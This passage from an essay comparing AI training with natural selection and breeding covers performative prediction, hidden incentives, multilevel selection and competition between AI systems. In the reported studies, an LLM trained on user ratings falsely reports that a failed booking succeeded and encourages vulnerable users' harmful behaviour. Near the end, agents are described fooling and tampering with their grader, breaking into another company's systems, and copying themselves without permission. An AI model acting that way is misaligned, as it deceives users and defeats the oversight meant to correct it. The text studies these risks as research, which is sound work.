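| Fixed dataset | The dataset | None |
| Reinforcement learning with resets | The model's own actions, until the reset | An animal choosing its surroundings |
| Retraining on users' reactions | The model's behaviour and its lasting effects on users | Ecological inheritance |

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of this kind of feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

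One of their proofs contains a case simple enough to work through by hand. As an invented illustration, suppose a meal service estimates how many grams of salt its customers like in a dish. People who have never eaten its meals like 1 gram. But customers get used to what they eat, so each gram the service puts in raises the amount they like by ε grams. If the service uses θ grams, its customers come to like

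1 + εθ.

The service starts with θ at 1 gram. Each month it measures what they like and adopts the average as its new θ, which minimises squared error on the latest data.

| ε | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 10 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Grows without limit |
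| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 18.5 | Grows without limit |

The process can stop only where θ = 1 + εθ, which gives θ = 1/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.5, this is 2 grams. Customers then like exactly the amount the service uses, so its error is zero, further retraining changes nothing, and the latest data alone would not reveal a problem. But the service now uses twice as much salt as people wanted at the start, and when ε is 0.9, it uses ten times as much.

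Feedback can also push outcomes away from the prediction. Drivers avoid roads where heavy traffic is forecast, for example, which corresponds to a negative ε. When ε is −0.5, the process settles at about 0.67, closer to the original value than when ε is 0.5. With other kinds of feedback, the process never settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a prediction below one-half makes the outcome 1 and a prediction of one-half or more makes it 0, so repeated retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

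Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β.

ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model's parameters. γ is the least sharply the loss can curve around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the salt example breaks down at ε = 1.

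This guarantee covers well-behaved loss functions, which don't include the loss of a large neural network as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, which is more natural because users react to what a model does and never see its weights. But nobody knows the value of ε for a chatbot and its users, so we can't use the theory to determine whether a real product is closer to 0.1 or to 1.

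### Fitting a shifted target and moving it on purpose

The meal service changed people's tastes unintentionally while it kept adjusting to them. A system that took its own influence into account could behave quite differently, as another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples shows.

Suppose a forecaster predicts an election in which voters like to back a winner. The favourite's chance of winning is 60 percent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecaster that repeatedly adjusts to the results settles at 63.3 percent, which matches the favourite's real chance. If it announces 70 percent instead, the real chance rises to only 65 percent, so the forecast is five points too high. Yet its average squared error falls slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230, because a more lopsided election is easier to predict.

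A predictor can therefore achieve low error by exaggerating in a way that makes the world more predictable, and even a forecast that matches the outcome without exaggeration may have little value. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape their own data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. The salt example suggests they need not be valuable.

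Whether training produces the honest forecaster or the exaggerating one depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with plenty of capacity and experience. They built two very simple tests to find out what makes a learner start acting on hidden incentives.

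In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the first number fully predictable in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent does not account for this later benefit, because it adjusts the guesses only to reduce the current round's error.

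The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method that trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess high had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied. With large populations, this often produced learners that sacrificed accuracy now for an easier task later, even though the loss and the task were unchanged. The added step works like natural selection on a small scale, and it favoured learners for consequences of their guesses that gradient descent did not account for.

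In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own past. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Again, the plain algorithm behaved as intended, and population-based training often did not. A different algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs without any extra layer, and in those runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

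Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which recommending an article always increases interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the recommendations visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so the behavior of weak systems may be a poor guide to that of stronger ones. Krueger and colleagues built some shift into the simulation, so their finding is that changing the training method increased it.

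The proposed remedy moves learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's changes go to another learner. This worked well in both simple tests, for the same reason that natural selection only weakly favours improving a habitat when rivals share the benefit. But it did not work well in the news simulation, and it is hard to see how a company could apply it to a product whose versions all serve the same public.

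### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the latest version of the model talked with these users. The team then trained it towards conversations the users had given a thumbs-up and away from those they had given a thumbs-down. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

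The model began with safety training and behaved well in most cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs if they wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it reported that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings and users couldn't see the tool.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users in the personal-problems setting vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98 percent did not prevent this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

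The remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but otherwise had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

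Some of this is self-caused shift, because the model's replies determined which conversations it learned from. But the same kinds of simulated users came back in every round with the same weaknesses, so the model learned to exploit its surroundings rather than change them. It came closest to changing them in the advice setting, where it could persuade a user to do something risky, and the user's enjoyment then improved later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, where lasting influence should bring more reward, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

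Something similar happened in a real product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

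User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. If developers use the same kind of feedback to train and test a model, a model that has learned to please people will tend to pass the test.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can push a widely used model in a direction its developer doesn't want. It doesn't show that the model had first changed its users, since they may have liked flattery all along. OpenAI gives better evidence of changed users elsewhere in its account, where it reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. OpenAI writes that AI and society "have co-evolved". A chatbot that people find easy to confide in does seem to change what they ask of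 it, and those conversations can then influence its training.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may well reduce flattery that people tire of. But it could also create the incentive that Krueger and colleagues worried about, because a reward that arrives months later can reinforce a model for changing what its users want.

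### Does the trainer build the environment?

OpenAI could withdraw its model because people were watching the results and were free to intervene. Nobody oversaw natural selection in this way. Some critics of the evolution analogy therefore prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding. A breeder decides which dogs have puppies, and also where the dogs live and which tasks they must perform. Developers likewise choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards.

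Dogs make the comparison look fairly encouraging. They have lower resting levels of a stress hormone than wolves and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Breeders wanted good companions and largely got them, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't pursue inclusive fitness.

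Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made an earlier version of this argument in 2022, in reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He imagined breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, and thought they would quite plausibly keep both traits across the range of present human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them ran the breeding carefully, he expected it to fail only at abilities far beyond ours. He held this conclusion more tentatively than Yudkowsky held his, and did not treat it as proof that alignment is easy.

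The environment that shaped human motives was partly an accident and partly the work of people who did not know they were affecting selection. A developer, however, can look for situations in which two possible goals would lead to different behaviour and add them to training. For instance, a developer who wants the maze system to seek out doors can include some blue ones.

An experiment by Dalla Riva shows how a trainer can restore a distinction that the training data left out. He trained language models on computer code, then tested whether they predicted valid code better than code with its brackets scrambled. When all brackets were removed from the training text, the models' average score was −0.002, meaning they did not distinguish the two. Restoring a tenth of the possible bracketed code raised the score to 0.46, and restoring all of it raised the score to 0.78. Nobody had labelled any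 code as valid or invalid. The models were very small, though, and recognising a bracket is much easier than acquiring a good motive.

Breeding is limited both as a comparison and as a method. Even a very good dog may not want what people want. If dogs had superhuman intelligence, they might fill the world with happy dogs and replace us with owners who never got tired of throwing balls. Breeders would have time to notice signs of such preferences and select against them, but only if the signs appeared while they could still control the dogs.

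Breeders can also select for the wrong thing. People liked pugs' flat faces, which look a little like babies' faces, and bred for them until many pugs had trouble breathing. The breeders controlled the selection and got the faces they wanted, so the harm came from their own taste. A thumbs-up on an AI system's response also records a person's taste, so training on it can cause harm in the same way.

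When a company trains a model on customer ratings, it still decides how to use them, but millions of customers do part of the breeder's job of selecting. If the model influences those customers, it influences its own selection. The analogy with breeding works best when developers choose the data and judge the results themselves, and less well the more they rely on reactions that the model can affect.

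*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) tries to train a model without anyone acting as breeder. The researchers let copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write and run programs inside a simulated computer network. They kept records of the attempts that increased the storage space available to the model, trained it on those records, and used the retrained version to gather more. In short tests of one of the three resulting lineages, the average space gained per run rose from about 5 gigabytes for the original model to 18 after one round of retraining and about 26 by the thirteenth version.

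Dodgson and colleagues write that the environment does the selecting, without any reward or objective. That seems overstated. The environment did the scoring, but the researchers designed the network, told the model to free up space, and decided that only gains in space would count. They also replaced the network whenever the model had taken all the space it could or had damaged the system too badly to continue. Beavers that ruin a valley have to live with it or leave, but the model was given a new network, so training put little pressure on it to look after the old one.

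### When does the goal itself change?

If a developer freezes a model's weights before release, gradient descent cannot change the model's learned goal, however much the model changes the world. Its behaviour may still change, because the same goal can lead to different actions in new conditions. Information stored outside the weights can also change its behaviour. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made its flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

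When an AI system alters the data it is later trained on, that training can change its goal. Suppose one tutoring chatbot has the goal of getting good ratings, and another has the goal of giving correct answers. At first, students give high ratings to correct answers, so the two behave alike. Over time, both chatbots' friendly manner attracts students who mainly want reassurance, and the more demanding students leave. The first chatbot starts to flatter students, though its goal has not changed. The second behaves as before until its developer retrains it on the new students' ratings. That training favours flattery over accuracy, and may replace the chatbot's goal with a different one.

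Both chatbots end up flattering their students, but they need different remedies. An early test with students who preferred flattery would have revealed the problem in the first chatbot, whose goal was wrong from the beginning, but not in the second, whose goal was good until retraining damaged it. If the second chatbot's goals already included its students' confidence as well as their answers, new ratings might only change the balance between the two, without replacing either.

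The human case differs mainly in speed. Selection had little time to adjust people's motives to the world they built, whereas a company can retrain a model within weeks. OpenAI, for example, had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Frequent retraining can therefore prevent the lag that left people craving sugar, but it also fits the model to preferences that the model itself has changed, as happened with the meal service. The evolution analogy is used to warn that a model may learn a goal that differs from its training objective. The meal service's goal matched its objective, and it still served twice the salt that people had originally wanted. It could have discovered this only by asking people who had never eaten its meals.

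## Does selection between groups matter for AI training?

The evolution analogy also assumes that selection acts at only one level. Multilevel selection acts both between groups and between the individuals inside them, and the two levels can favour opposite behaviour. A villager who shares food may leave fewer children than a neighbour who only takes it, while a village of sharers outgrows a village of takers. If competition between villages helped to form human motives, the analogy may be wrong about what people evolved to do. Whole AI systems compete too, because companies train many models, release a few and try to win customers from one another.

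### Altruists who lose everywhere and still gain

In a simple example, two groups have 100 members each. Altruists make up 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. Every member has a baseline of 2 offspring. The altruists keep watch for predators, which gives every member of their group another 5p offspring, where p is the group's share of altruists. Each altruist has 1 fewer offspring because it keeps watch. Offspring behave like their parents and stay in the group.

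| | 80 percent altruists | 20 percent altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 400 of 520 | 40 of 280 | 440 of 800 |
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists' share after | 76.9% | 14.3% | 55% |

Altruists lose ground in both groups, yet their overall share rises, because the group with more of them grows much faster.

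The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits this change into two parts:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here the units are the two groups. The share of altruists in a group is z, the change in that share within the group is Δz, and the change in the overall share is Δz̄. A group's relative fitness, w, is its average number of offspring per member divided by the average for the whole population. E means the average over groups. The between-group part is the covariance, cov(w, z), which is positive when groups with more altruists grow faster, and the within-group part is E(w Δz).

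Members of the altruistic group average 5.2 offspring, compared with 2.8 in the other group and 4 overall. Dividing each group's average by the overall average gives w values of 1.3 and 0.7. The altruistic group is 0.3 above average in both w and z, and the other group is 0.3 below in both, so the between-group part is 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09. The altruists' share falls by 0.031 in the altruistic group and by 0.057 in the other. Multiplying each change by its group's w gives −0.04 in both cases, so the within-group part is −0.04. The two parts add up to +0.05, which is the rise in the altruists' overall share from 50 to 55 percent.

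The result depends on the altruists being unevenly spread between groups. If all 200 individuals lived in one group, everybody would gain 2.5 offspring from the watch-keeping, but altruists would leave 3.5 offspring each and the others 4.5, so the altruists' share would fall to about 44 percent. With two groups that never mix, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 62 percent in the third generation and then declines towards zero, because they keep losing ground inside both groups. Altruism lasts only if something keeps recreating the difference between groups, such as altruists leaving to found new groups together.

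### The same answer from Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, gives the same result without a term for competition between groups. An altruist's watch-keeping adds a total of 5 offspring across the group and reduces the altruist's own offspring by 1, so b is 5 and c is 1. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely altruists are than others to have altruists around them. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 percent altruist, and the average non-altruist lives in one that is 32 percent altruist, so r is the difference, 0.36. That makes rb 1.8, which exceeds c, and altruism spreads. Subtracting c from rb leaves 0.8, which is the gap between the altruists' average of 4.4 offspring and the non-altruists' 3.6.

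This agreement arises because, in a population like this one, the relatedness of group members equals the share of the total variance in altruism that lies between groups. The variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so that share is also 0.36. Hamilton recognized this connection and rewrote his theory with Price's equation in the 1970s.

The objection that the evolution analogy leaves out groups is therefore much weaker. Inclusive fitness already covers the effect of selection between groups, as long as relatedness (r) is measured across everyone in the group and not just close family. Someone who prefers the multilevel description would still predict the same gene frequencies and find that people who use contraception aren't maximising fitness.

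The multilevel description can be very useful in practice, though. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, wanted to breed hens that do well in crowded cages. A hen can lay more eggs than her cage-mates partly by bullying them, so breeding from the best individual layers may produce more bullies. Muir instead housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected whole cages. In results published in 1996, annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third, close to the 9.1 percent among unselected hens that lived alone. Over the experiment, annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Because the cage-mates were relatives, inclusive fitness explains the result equally well. The experiment is good evidence that a breeder can change social behaviour fast by selecting groups, but in the wild, the members of a group seldom all survive or all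 die together.

### One process or several?

Biologists still argue about the two methods, even if both give the same results. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness theory works only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up. They thought ordinary models of selection in structured populations worked better. They proposed that colonies with sterile workers began when offspring stayed at a nest worth defending, and that high relatedness was more a consequence of colony life than its cause. The next year 137 biologists signed a reply arguing that inclusive fitness theory is as general as natural selection itself.

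Some evidence favours the defenders of Hamilton's rule. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of 267 species of ants, bees and wasps. In all eight lineages that had separately evolved eusocial colonies, the ancestral females mated with only one male. This makes workers as closely related to their sisters as possible, as we would expect from Hamilton's rule.

The mathematical complaint is stronger. If two guards are worth more than twice as much as one, b depends on how many guards there already are. Defenders can recalculate b and c as averages for each population, and the rule then always holds. But a rule that we can fit to any outcome afterwards predicts little by itself. The Price equation has the same weakness, since it is true of any change.

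The Price equation can also give a positive between-group part when belonging to a group has no effect on fitness. George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. Suppose fast deer leave 3 offspring and slow deer leave 2, whatever herd they live in, and that of two equal-sized herds, one is 80 percent fast and the other 20 percent. The faster herd grows more, so the between-group part of the change in the proportion of fast deer is +0.036, although no deer gains anything from its herd-mates. We have to look at how the deer live to know that this isn't group selection in any interesting sense.

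Bourrat's *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* argues that levels of selection are different accounts of one process. People who think the levels are separate often cite sexual reproduction. Asexual organisms outbreed sexual ones because they don't make half their offspring male, yet asexual species tend to go extinct sooner. So selection seems to favour asexual individuals but sexual species. Bourrat replies that the two comparisons cover different lengths of time. Offspring counts cover a short period in which conditions are probably stable, whereas extinction rates cover a long one in which conditions change. Over the long period, sexual individuals also do better, so the two levels no longer conflict.

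In the watch-keeping example, the periods are already equal, and the average altruist leaves more offspring than the average non-altruist, just as the altruistic group grows faster. Someone who believes in separate levels could answer that these averages mix two social environments, and that altruists do worse than non-altruists within each. Okasha holds that the levels are real. Bourrat accepts multilevel models as tools, so the disagreement is about how to describe the causes and doesn't affect the forecast.

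The human case is more contested and depends heavily on evidence. Migration and intermarriage make neighbouring groups genetically similar, which weakens genetic selection between them. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that about 0.5 percent of genetic variance lies between neighbouring countries, compared with about 8 percent of the variance in people's answers to a survey of values. If we use these figures as r, the benefit of helping one's group must be 200 times what the helper loses for the behaviour to spread genetically, but only 12.5 times for it to spread as a custom. Supporters of cultural group selection conclude that customs which helped groups expand, such as norms of sharing or loyalty in war, spread as those groups replaced or absorbed others.

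Selection between groups would have been slow. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate in 1995 that a single custom that benefits the group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Critics such as Steven Pinker object that a conquering society doesn't produce copies of itself, and that people often adopt useful customs because somebody thought of them or imposed them. The survey figures don't resolve this objection, because they show that countries differ in their values but not that these differences decide which countries grow.

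### One network has no rivals

When gradient descent trains a single network, no rival networks exist, so there is no variance between groups or inside them. Something of the theory survives all the same. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with a population of networks, each with its own weights, and uses the Price equation to follow the average weights as the better networks multiply. The part due to selection is the slope of fitness on the weights, multiplied by the variance in the weights. Frank then lets the networks become more and more alike. In the limit only one remains, and the slope becomes the gradient that a programmer would calculate. With other influences added, the general form is

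Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the weights and f is the slope of performance. M rescales the step, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the variation present in the population, while in plain gradient descent it is a constant that the programmer sets.

So gradient descent and natural selection both follow a slope, as in the evolution analogy. But selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary, however useful the change would be, whereas gradient descent can adjust any weight that affects the loss. Frank calls the formula a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and we can't use it to predict which goals a network will learn.

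The conflict between levels also disappears when a developer trains a single model by gradient descent, which makes training simpler than evolution in this respect. The t variant in mice can spread at its carriers' expense, but a weight in a network can't do the same, because gradient descent changes it only according to its effect on the whole network's loss.

### Where AI systems do compete

Populations appear when developers train several agents together. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately used multilevel selection. In one of their games, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the network that chose each agent's actions, and a second network gave the agent an additional, internal reward. When the team selected the internal rewards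 for the success of the whole group, the agents learned to cooperate. Selecting them for individual success in randomly mixed groups worked much worse. This resembles Muir's cages, and here selection did affect what the agents pursued, because it determined which behaviour their training reinforced.

Selection can also act on systems that do not learn. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same weights, and the agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the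 five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy there rose from 37 to 94 percent over the 25 rounds. The other market charged 1 unit per token (a word or piece of a word) of output and had no fine for mistakes. Agents there initially used about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 percent. The surviving prompts contained instructions like "Silence is mandatory". The model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right, so selecting for brevity unintentionally selected for errors too.

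Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewording alone tends to make prompts more careful. That tendency may explain some of the rise to 94 percent. The fall to 10 percent was in the opposite direction, so selection is its only plausible cause. The experiment is artificial, since the agents never traded or otherwise interacted, but companies do pay by the token, and many never check the answers.

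### Would competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will similarly favor far worse traits in AI. Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticizing it. Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. On Hendrycks's account, AI systems meet all three, because there are many models, some are copied more than others, and new ones resemble successful old ones. He argues that companies and governments that give the most effective agents the most freedom will beat those that hold back, and that an agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. He therefore expects the winning agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and bound by weak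 moral constraints.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system aims to do so. In nature, helping evolves mainly among relatives and among partners who can repay it. Hendrycks doubts that AI systems much more capable than people would have either reason to help us. Hamilton's rule adds to this worry. Copies of one model are as closely related as clones, so the rule would predict plenty of cooperation among them, but that cooperation need not extend to humans.

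Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, think Hendrycks shifts from one meaning of natural selection to another. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, where an aggressive dog is likely to be put down before it has puppies. They argue that selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, and that the selection of AI systems isn't blind because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild and competing with its relatives. They define domestication by who controls reproduction, so they count AI systems as domesticated. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems for killing.

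They aren't very worried about competition between firms either. Flying became safer while airlines were competing for customers, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, helped by strict regulation.

But in these cases people could see the failure and knew whom to blame. The watch-keeping example suggests why this matters: if the airline that pays for safety gains passengers, safety spreads, but if every airline gains equally from its spending, the airline that pays falls behind. Much of the harm that AI might do, such as slowly worsening people's judgement or causing a disaster that harms everyone, wouldn't fall mainly on the company responsible. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is more opaque than aircraft and has many more uses, but reply that neither fact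 would make selection favour an instinct for self-preservation. They are probably right, but a careless or deceptive product can be profitable even if it has no such instinct.

A clever system might also work out what its selectors want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because the system would already need selfish motives, and that a sudden deception of this kind wouldn't be natural selection. They concede that these points would be little comfort if the deception succeeded.

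The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in April 2026. In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and people gradually lose control. Ecosystem conditions have produced cheating and parasitism even among very simple programs. In a system called Tierra, for example, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites soon evolved.

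Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing by themselves, or "going feral", would be dangerous. The dispute is over how safe it is for humans to act as breeders of AI. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with livestock is misleading. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't weaken human control, but AI developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. Any imperfect control will also select for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

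Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, since a chess program can only play chess. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry has a stronger reply to this: medieval farmers also bred crops without any central plan, and their varied tastes produced many varieties rather than one dangerous one. Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite it as a step towards an ecosystem, but people still chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

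The biologists' best argument, made by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*, is that breeders of AI can judge only its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in a million, testers who run 100,000 conversations have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. That is true, but a company may run millions of copies of a bad model, whereas a bad puppy was only one dog.

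Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in computers. Boudry maintains that today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would otherwise wait for input. An episode at OpenAI in 2026 is hard to reconcile with that view. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test of their abilities, and that the agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But these agents were produced by a laboratory's own training, not by generations of competition in the wild. They are evidence that a breeder can get something it didn't want, but they are little help in judging how close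 we are to an ecosystem.

Nobody has said exactly where the boundary between the two conditions lies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds, since regulators can't otherwise tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need control.

Lo and Zhao model mathematically what might happen in between. Each AI lineage divides its effort between helping people and copying itself. Copies share weights and computers, so they can all fail together, and people then choose which lineages to restore. If people restore the helpful ones first, helping insures a lineage against these failures, so selection can favour it even though it slows copying in normal times. Benefits that reach every lineage equally don't have this effect, just as the altruists lost out when all 200 individuals shared one group. Under some conditions, the requirement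 for full helpfulness has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of relatedness.

The insurance becomes worthless once AI systems can restore themselves. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they check. When the checks are unreliable, severe penalties can favour systems that merely look obedient. These results come from mathematical models, which assume that lineages multiply according to their own success. That is less true while a few companies decide what to release.

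### New goals or new market shares?

The Price equation also helps show how competition affects AI goals. Let the units now be the AI models in use, let z be how often a model flatters people, and let w be the relative growth in its use. Then cov(w, z) is the change in the average rate of flattery that comes from people switching between models, and E(w Δz) is the change that comes from changes in the models themselves.

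Suppose a flattering assistant handles one in ten conversations, an honest one handles the rest, and use of the flattering assistant grows 10 percent faster each month. After about 23 months it has half the market. The average conversation now contains far more flattery, but neither model's weights or goals have changed. If the makers of the honest assistant then retrain it to win back customers, E(w Δz) also becomes positive, and the training may give it a new goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "Darwinian" selection among existing models and "Lamarckian" evolution, in which later models inherit learned improvements.

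The arithmetic markets were of the Darwinian kind. The underlying model did not change, although its users would have noticed a huge difference. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's view that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. That describes training well, but customers and companies choose among whole systems, and their choices influence what developers train next.

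Hendrycks's argument could therefore be right even if the evolution analogy is wrong, and vice versa. Even if every AI had exactly the goal its developer intended, competition would still be a worry because the developers with the worst aims might win.

Choosing among finished models also does little to close the gap that the analogy predicts. If a developer trained ten of the maze systems and released the one with the highest training score, the choice would be no better than random, because systems that seek the door and systems that seek red score equally well in training.

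## What passes between generations besides genes?

Organisms inherit more than DNA, although the evolution analogy treats DNA as the only thing that parents pass on. Children in Lyon speak French because the people around them do, and a chick from a large egg starts life with more yolk, whatever its genes. Non-genetic inheritance has three main channels: chemical marks on DNA, parental effects, and social learning. Some biologists add ecological inheritance, such as the soil that earthworms leave behind. Mesoudi, Blanchet and colleagues (2013), in *Is Non-genetic Inheritance Just a Proximate Mechanism?*, argue that such channels call for changes to evolutionary theory. How much a channel can contribute to evolution depends heavily on how long its effects last.

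### Why persistence matters

Suppose dry weather makes each generation of a plant grow its roots d millimetres longer, and a fraction v of any extra length survives transmission to the next generation. If a generation inherits an extra length A, it adds d and passes on v(A + d). The inherited length stops growing when A = v(A + d), which gives

A = vd/(1 − v).

| Fraction surviving each transmission (v) | Inherited change eventually | Left of a single change after 10 generations |
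|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | d | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 4d | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19d | 60% |
| 0.999 | 999d | 99% |

Raising the accuracy of transmission, v, from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the inherited change by 19, even though v itself less than doubles. For DNA, v is so close to 1 that small changes can add up over millions of years.

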